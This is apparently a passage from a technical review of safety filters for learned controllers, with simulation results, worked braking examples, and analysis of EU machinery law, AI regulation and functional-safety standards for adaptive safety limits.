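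A filter can be too strict even when its safe set is the whole kernel. At 40 m and 20 m/s, the barrier filter with α = 1 requires braking at 4 m/s². Coasting for another tenth of a second would leave 38 m, still more than the 33.3 m needed, so a perfect filter would allow it. This strictness comes from the choice of α, which engineers have to make whether they derived the barrier function or learned it.

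Learned filters have a further problem because rewarding only safety doesn't train them to be permissive. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* therefore adds a training term that favours less restrictive filtering. Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to their own method but note that it doesn't guarantee anything about their learned filter, which only approximates a perfect one.

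### Testing the theorem

Oh and colleagues trained a simulated two-wheeled car on two tasks. In one, it had to reach a goal without touching any of four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the other, it earned reward for driving fast around a circle inside a wall. They compared two filters, both based on a fallback policy learned beforehand. One filter used a learned value function to decide whether a state was safe. The other simulated up to 100 steps of the fallback policy after each proposed action and accepted the action only if the car could stop.

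Each method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task. The car never broke the safety rule with the simulating filter. It sometimes did with the value-function filter, but less often than with CPO or soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm run without a filter. With both filters, the final rewards matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods. On the circle task, the car learned faster and earned a clearly higher reward with the simulating filter, perhaps because the filter kept it from wasting time on runs that ended at the wall.

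This is good evidence that a strict filter doesn't have to prevent a controller from learning well. It is weaker evidence for the theorem's exact claim, because nobody knows the best safe reward on these tasks, and the filtered policies may have fallen short of it. The simulating filter also had a perfect model, since it used the same simulator as the task.

### When different proposals have the same result

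In the braking example, proposals to coast, accelerate or brake gently at 34 m all lead to braking at 4 m/s². Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). All these proposals produce the same next state and reward, so an accurate critic assigns them the same value. Many algorithms improve a policy by following the slope of the critic's estimate, which is zero here. If the best action is to brake at 5 m/s², a policy that proposes coasting can't learn from this slope to brake harder.

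This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers the best possible policy and algorithms that are guaranteed to converge. Practical algorithms with neural networks can get stuck before they find that policy.

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty whenever the filter intervenes:

penalty = w·(proposed action − filtered action)²

With w = 1, the penalty is about 16 for coasting at 34 m and about 1 for braking at 3 m/s², so training favors harder braking. The penalty doesn't have to lower the best possible reward, because a policy can avoid it by proposing the filtered action. But a policy that varies its actions at random will sometimes cross the limit, so a large penalty can push it further inside the limit than necessary.

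Markgraf and colleagues tested such remedies in simulations of a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy system. The remedies usually helped, but a heavy penalty made the pendulum controller much worse. In the navigation task, where the best path runs close to obstacles, every remedy slightly reduced the performance of one of the two algorithms.

### Switching abruptly to a fallback controller

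The signal is weaker still if the filter hands control to a fallback controller, because the action then doesn't depend on the policy's proposal at all. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, replace this switch with a gradual mixture:

action = (1 − λ)·(policy's action) + λ·(fallback action)

λ = (e^(p·(1 − m)) − 1)/(e^p − 1)

Here m is a safety margin that falls from 1 well inside the safe set to 0 at its edge, and the program learns the sharpness p during training. With p = 5, the fallback controller has a weight of 8% at m = 0.5, 60% at m = 0.1 and 100% at the edge. If the policy proposes coasting at m = 0.1 and the fallback is full braking, the vehicle brakes at about 3.6 m/s². A change in the policy's proposed action changes the final action by 40% as much, so training still gets a signal.

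The researchers compared this method with abrupt switching on four simulated tasks, with five seeds each. Both methods used the same fallback controller and safe set, which they derived from simplified linear models. The table gives the average reward, followed by the average number of safety violations:

| Task | SAC, no filter | Abrupt switching | Gradual mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 478.6 / 74.4 | 384.5 / 0 | 477.7 / 0 |
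| Blood glucose | −155.0 / 24.4 | −124.0 / 0 | −131.2 / 0 |
| Quadrotor | 0.6 / 2,437 | 17.5 / 50 | 740.8 / 0 |
| Four-legged robot | 601.5 / 1,896 | 1,880.5 / 0.2 | 2,015.2 / 0 |

The quadrotor result is decisive, but on the four-legged robot the rewards varied so much between seeds that the difference could be due to chance. On blood glucose, abrupt switching did slightly better. The paper also reports many violations with a barrier filter, but that filter used constraints such as the cart's position limit directly as barrier functions. It therefore had the same weakness as the rule "stay at least 5 m from the wall", and its failures are weak evidence about properly derived barriers.

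A further test with the pole and cart gives better evidence about the cause. The fallback controller always steered the cart towards the centre, while the task was to hold it either at the centre or 0.1 m or 0.2 m away. For the two off-centre targets, interventions under abrupt switching stopped decreasing after about 20,000 steps, and the critic's errors rose sharply. With the gradual mixture, the policy kept relying less on the fallback. The limit was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the filter intervened.

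The gradual mixture is also more cautious than it needs to be, because it alters some actions that were already safe. With λ = 0.6, a vehicle could coast only if its policy proposed accelerating at 9 m/s², which few vehicles can do. The mixture therefore isn't a perfect filter in the theorem's sense, although here the better learning signal seems to have outweighed the lost freedom.

Cao and colleagues also measured the cost of a smaller safe set. They moved the threshold for full intervention from the edge of the set (0) towards its centre (1), where the fallback controls everything. These are the rewards with the gradual mixture:

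| Threshold | Pole on a cart | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 477.7 | 498.0 | 3,484.7 |
| 0.25 | 476.6 | 564.0 | 2,549.6 |
| 0.5 | 475.2 | 740.8 | 2,015.2 |
| 0.75 | 469.4 | 693.8 | 1,479.2 |
| 1 | 304.3 | 9.9 | 1,416.6 |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 reduced the four-legged robot's reward by 42%, but it also reduced its average number of violations from one to zero. The cart lost almost no reward until the fallback took over completely. The quadrotor did best at 0.5, although halving the permitted range of sᵀPs, the quantity that defines the set, leaves only 1.6% of the set's volume in twelve dimensions. As with Massiani and colleagues' undersized set for the hovership, the size of a safe set doesn't reliably predict the performance it allows, which depends on whether the set excludes states that a good policy needs.

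### Policies that depend on the filter

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained robots using SAC with a barrier filter. When they removed the filter after training, the robots collided in 98% of episodes. The filter had hidden the consequences of unsafe actions the policy proposed and kept near-collision states out of the training data.

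To address this, the team had the policy learn only from the actions the robots carried out, and trained it to copy the filter's corrections in artificial near-collision states. When run without the filter, the new policies had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes in which each robot used only its own sensors. When the robots could observe the whole scene, they still collided in up to 8.3% of episodes in the hardest setting.

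Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, made a similar comparison with a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross a room full of obstacles. Their filter checks whether the robot could still come to a stop without a collision. It predicts the stopping manoeuvre at 20 points over the next four seconds and combines the results into one barrier condition. The table gives the share of successful runs on the training maps, with each method's filter switched off and on:

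| Method | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| SAFTER | 95.1% | 99.7% |
| SEA-Nav | 89.7% | 91.2% |
| CBF-RL | 84.3% | 84.8% |
| CBF-CF, which checks only present safety | 76.6% | 90.1% |

CBF-CF depended most on its filter, while SAFTER's policy had learned to navigate fairly safely without one. A filter can also speed up or slow down learning. SAFTER reached 90% success in training with 31% fewer transitions than SAC without a filter, while the methods whose filters checked only present safety needed about 5% to 7% more.

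Part of SAFTER's success came from calculating, during training, exactly how each change in the proposal would affect the filtered action. If the filter blocks any increase in forward speed but leaves sideways movement free, for example, training concentrates on sideways movement. Cinun and Hu also trained a version with the same filter but assumed in this calculation that every change would pass through unaltered. Success on the least familiar test map fell from 61.4% to 6.2%. Removing a reward that discouraged interventions from SAFTER raised success on that map to 76.2%, but lowered it from 98.8% to 95.6% on the most familiar one.

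SAFTER's successful runs on new maps took 13% to 14% longer than CBF-CF's. Its caution may explain only part of this difference, because SAFTER succeeded more often and its average may include harder runs that CBF-CF failed.

Depending on the filter doesn't reduce a policy's performance as long as the filter stays on, as the theorem assumes. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) makes cooperation with the filter a goal of training and uses the same filter afterwards. But *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that the filter's guarantee doesn't carry over to the policy. Engineers should therefore test the policy in simulation with the filter off to see what would happen if the filter failed.

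### Measuring the two costs separately

The way a limit is obtained lowers performance when it makes the safe set too small. A derived limit may be based on an assumption of weak brakes or on a simplified model, and an estimated one may include a wide margin because data is scarce. The way the filter is built lowers performance when a better α, a smoother intervention or a more accurate learning signal would improve it with the same safe set. The largest losses in these experiments came from how the filter was built, but no experiment compared derived and estimated limits while keeping everything else the same.

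Zhang and colleagues' test with the moving point came closest, but it didn't measure the two costs separately.

The pole on a cart would suit a fuller test, since it has only four state variables and a grid calculation can find its viability kernel. Researchers could calculate the best reward of any safe controller, R_best, and the best reward that a given filter permits, R_filter. They would then train a policy behind that filter and measure its reward, R_trained. The total loss splits into two parts:

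R_best − R_trained = (R_best − R_filter) + (R_filter − R_trained)

The first part is the performance lost to caution, and the second is the performance lost to imperfect learning. The researchers would repeat this for a derived and an estimated limit, each with abrupt switching and with a gradual mixture, and give both limits the same budget of real measurements. They would have to compare limits with equal failure rates, because a controller can earn more than R_best under a limit that permits fatal actions. If the first part differed between the two limits under the same type of intervention, the difference would come from how the limits were obtained. If performance depended mostly on the type of intervention, engineers would gain more from improving the filter than from replacing the limit.

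## What regulators and safety standards require

A manufacturer that sells a machine must meet legal as well as technical requirements when it chooses the machine's safety limit. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will be the main European law for learned controllers in industrial equipment from 20 January 2027. It covers powered machines with moving parts, such as robot arms and warehouse trucks, but not road vehicles, aircraft, seagoing ships or machines built for temporary use in research laboratories. The laboratory exemption would apply to many of the robots in published experiments, but not to products based on them.

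### Changing a limit while the machine learns

The most relevant rule applies to every control system, whether or not it learns. The manufacturer must establish the limits of the machine's safety functions as part of a risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation. This requirement explicitly covers the machine's learning phase. A safety function is one that serves to remove or reduce a risk, so a safety filter qualifies. The regulation doesn't define "limits", but the boundary a filter enforces is an obvious example.

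Suppose a warehouse truck travels at up to 4 m/s, and its manufacturer expects the brakes to slow it by at least 1.6 m/s² with a full load on a dusty floor. The truck then needs 5 m to stop, so the manufacturer sets that as the limit. In its first month at a warehouse, the truck carries only light loads and always stops within 4 m, so its software refits the limit to 4 m, which is the kind of change the rule forbids. The first time the truck carries a full load over dust, it could hit an obstacle at about 1.8 m/s.

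However, it forbids only changes that could cause a hazard. The software could presumably lengthen the distance to 6 m if braking earlier created no new danger, such as a shifting load. A manufacturer that wants an adaptive limit might therefore set 5 m as the minimum in the risk assessment and let the learned limit vary only above it. The wording seems to allow this, although an inspector might interpret it more strictly.

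Control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" must meet three further requirements. They must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. They must record data about their software's safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must be able to produce a year of these records. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

A defined movement space is closer to a failure set than to a safety limit, so the manufacturer still has to work out how far from the edge of that space the truck must start braking.

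All control systems must also have a log of the safety software versions uploaded after the sale, covering the previous five years. This helps against drift because an investigator can find out which limit the truck was using on the day of an accident. But both kinds of record are only for demonstrating compliance when a national authority asks for them.

The manufacturer can still retrain a limit on its own computers and send customers a new version. Under the regulation, a change is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. Planned software updates count as part of the machine's lifetime, and the manufacturer has to aim for safety throughout that lifetime. The risk assessment must also cover any hazards the manufacturer can foresee from the machine's intended learning.

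Wear is the best reason for changing a limit in service, and the regulation mostly deals with it through maintenance. The machine's instructions must specify the inspections that safety requires and, where appropriate, which parts wear out and when to replace them. If the truck's brakes fall below 1.6 m/s², the owner is supposed to repair them rather than let the software increase the stopping distance. This works well for brakes, which a mechanic can test, but less well if the changed quantity is hidden in the weights of a safety critic.

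None of these rules specifies how the manufacturer must determine the 5 m distance. In its risk assessment, the manufacturer has to identify the hazards, estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, and reduce the risk where necessary. It could calculate the distance from the brakes' specification or fit it to several hundred recorded stops.

### When an outside assessor has to approve the limit

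Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), a summary of the law, lists six categories that need a third-party assessment. Two of them concern machine learning. The first is safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. The second is machinery with such a system built in, for which the assessment covers only that system.

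A learned controller does not fall into either category if a separate, conventional filter ensures safety. This gives manufacturers a commercial reason to build the filter without machine learning.

The regulation is less clear about a safety critic that stopped learning before the sale, because it doesn't define "self-evolving". Read narrowly, the term covers only systems that keep changing in service. Intertek (2025), a certification company, favours a broader reading that considers what a system is capable of as well as when it learns. A system trained before the sale could then count if its design lets it adapt its behaviour based on that training. Intertek also points out that most machine learning models have fixed parameters once in use. The choice of reading could therefore decide whether most learned safety components need an outside assessor or only a few.

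Official guidance may settle this, but in April 2026 the guide to the regulation was still being prepared and a subgroup was working on AI, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). The guide will not be binding. Reviewers were also checking about 670 existing standards against the new law, and meeting participants were concerned that these standards covered the AI requirements only partly. An assessor who receives a safety critic may therefore have no detailed standard to judge it against.

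### The 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which became law in July, changed how the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to machinery. The European Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that correspond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which will not apply to machines directly. The added requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to show that they comply. The amendment did not change the rule about learning phases, which still applies from January 2027.

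Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to the delay in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, arguing that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. They imagine a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a person stepping out from behind boxes, and nobody can find out why because the truck kept no record.

The Machinery Regulation only partly deals with this case. If the brake's software counts as self-evolving, the truck has to record its safety decisions, but the clause gives the driver no right to see the records. If the software is a frozen network and the narrow reading is correct, the clause doesn't apply. The objection is therefore strongest for frozen networks, which are probably the most common kind.

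The amendment also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. The definition now covers AI systems that their providers intend to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and excludes those meant solely for automation, efficiency or better performance. A learned controller that chooses the truck's route and speed would probably fall outside the definition, while a safety critic that overrides the controller would fall inside.

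This suits a truck that has both. But some designers might omit the filter and rely on a collision penalty in training, as in the penalty methods described earlier. If they then described the controller as an efficiency feature, the AI requirements might not cover it, even though people's safety depended on it. The general rules on control systems would still apply.

The amendment leaves aviation's own approval system in place. When the Commission adopts detailed rules on AI safety components under seven articles of EU aviation law, it must now take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. The amendment doesn't settle whether a flight controller may keep learning after approval, and it leaves that decision to aviation's own rules. A practical argument for approving only frozen versions is that each update weakens the evidence engineers gathered before it.

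### Advice for power stations and waterworks

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, government cybersecurity agencies in the United States and Australia, published guidance on using AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical processes such as dams, wastewater treatment and traffic. Agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were among the co-authors. Operators don't have to follow the guidance.

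The agencies list model drift among the risks, meaning that a model can become less accurate when it receives data unlike its training data or when the operator changes the production process. Freezing a limit does not prevent this. The agencies ask operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's performance falls below an acceptable level. A plant therefore needs a working conventional system and staff who still know how to use it.

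The agencies also write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these environments. It is unclear how far this extends to other kinds of AI. Their concern that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own applies to a safety critic too, but their other reason, that language models can produce plausible but false information, describes a fault that safety critics don't typically have. A frozen safety critic has more in common with the small, pre-trained predictive models they describe elsewhere than with a chatbot. Those models run in local controllers, with uses such as detecting anomalies and maintaining a known safe state.

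They recommend keeping people involved in decisions, especially where AI directly controls equipment. This is often impossible for individual actions. At 34 m and 20 m/s, the vehicle approaching the wall can coast for only a tenth of a second before it can no longer avoid a collision. But a person can approve a change to the limit, since that decision can usually wait hours or days.

The guidance leaves room for estimated limits. The agencies recommend updating models with new data and validating them in simulation before use. They also expect that, as operators gain experience, software safety thresholds can shift from setpoints to anomaly detection. A setpoint is a fixed value, such as a pressure of 8 bar at which a valve opens. An anomaly detector learns the pattern of normal operation and reacts to deviations from it. It might flag a pressure of 6 bar when the pump is off, which a setpoint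 of 8 bar would miss.

An anomaly detector measures how unusual a state is, not how dangerous it is. Suppose the normal pressure is 5 bar with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the detector raises an alarm at three standard deviations above normal, or 5.6 bar. A fault then raises the pressure by 0.1 bar a week, and the operator refits the detector every week. The alarm level rises with the pressure, so the detector may never react. After 30 weeks, the normal pressure is 8 bar and the alarm level is 8.6. A valve with a fixed setpoint of 8 bar would have opened by then. Adding anomaly detection to the setpoints that protect against known dangers therefore makes sense, but replacing those setpoints with it is risky.

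The agencies also ask operators to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Dangerous faults are rare, so false alarms can far outnumber them. Suppose a detector catches 95% of faults and raises a false alarm in 5% of normal hours. If one hour in 1,000 contains a fault, there will be about 50 false alarms for every real one, and staff may start to ignore the alarms.

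### Keeping the safety function separate from the AI

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with systems that must work correctly to keep people safe, such as emergency brakes. Its main standard, IEC 61508, distinguishes the equipment's ordinary control system from its safety functions. The ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), extends this approach to AI. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around equipment that an AI controls, and AI used to design safety functions.

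The report offers a scale for classifying these uses. The examples for the warehouse truck are illustrations, not taken from the report:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A safety critic that applies the brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | A network that reports a faulty brake sensor |
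| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A program that fits the stopping distance, which engineers then fix in ordinary braking software |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that makes no automatic decisions | A program that fits the level for a warning light |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The learned controller that the filter supervises |
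| D | Separated so well that it can't affect the safety function | A network that schedules next week's deliveries |

The learned controller fits level C, even though a filter is supposed to work with any controller. The report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes the demand rate, meaning how often the safety system has to act. Suppose faults in sensors, electronics or brakes make the truck's filter fail once in every 10,000 times the truck needs it. If the controller needs correcting ten times a year, the filter will fail about once in 1,000 years. If further training makes the controller faster and it needs correcting ten times a day, the filter will fail about once in 2.7 years.

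The limit is the same in both cases, and its proof could be flawless. The proof shows that the truck stays safe if the filter and brakes work, but not how often they will fail. So engineers have to measure how often a retrained controller relies on the filter, even if it can keep the same derived limit. Manufacturers could do this cheaply in simulation by counting the filter's interventions before and after each update.

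ISO/IEC warn that continuously improving a model used in a safety function undermines its verification, because the model's behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. They also note that learning from more and more observations can overemphasise common cases and neglect rare but critical ones, as happens when failures disappear from a training program's data.

ISO/IEC come closest to preferring derivation when they discuss scientific knowledge. Where people understand how the important quantities are related, as with speed and stopping distance, a model can be transparent and complete enough for engineers to show that it meets safety requirements. Where no scientific model exists, as with the bag of sweets, this is hard to show. ISO/IEC point out that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and that some explicitly forbid it, but they do not rule out using AI where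 there is no scientific model.

A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is preparing a more detailed series of specifications, TS 22440, according to BSI, the British standards body. The series covers the same three uses of AI, including conventional safety functions that guard an AI system. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

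### Fixed limits and derived limits

Most of these texts govern who may change a limit and when, and contain little about how to find it. This has some surprising consequences. Suppose a company sells safety filters as separate units for other manufacturers' trucks. If the filter is a conventional logic unit, EU law lets the company assess it without an outside body, provided that it fully applies official standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The likely treatment of five possible filters is:

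| Filter | Level in TR 5469 | Outside assessor in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Formula with a calculated stopping distance | None, if no AI was involved | Not needed if standards cover it |
| Formula with a distance fitted by machine learning and then fixed | B1 | Not needed if standards cover it |
| Safety critic, frozen before sale | A1 | Depends on the meaning of "self-evolving" |
| Neural barrier function, proved correct and frozen before sale | A1 | Depends on the meaning of "self-evolving" |
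| Safety critic that updates itself in service | A1 | Needed |

The rules treat a fitted number in a fixed formula the same as a calculated one, although the fitted number may be wrong at speeds that nobody tested. They also treat a neural barrier function with a complete proof the same as a frozen safety critic with none. The rules therefore favour limits that stay fixed and that people can inspect, whether derived or estimated. Derived limits usually have both properties, so in practice they benefit most.

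Regulators have good reasons to control who may change a limit. An inspector can see that a limit has changed by comparing two versions of the software, but needs far more expertise to judge a reachability calculation or a set of training data. Such a rule also works for hazards that nobody can model. However, it makes a bad limit as hard to change as a good one, which is a weakness of any frozen limit.

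The manufacturer must judge whether a limit was set correctly, and for self-evolving components the outside assessor must too. One company might present a proof based on a model of the brakes, while another might present 10,000 test runs without a collision. Until more detailed standards exist, both would have to persuade the assessor case by case, and two assessors could reasonably disagree.
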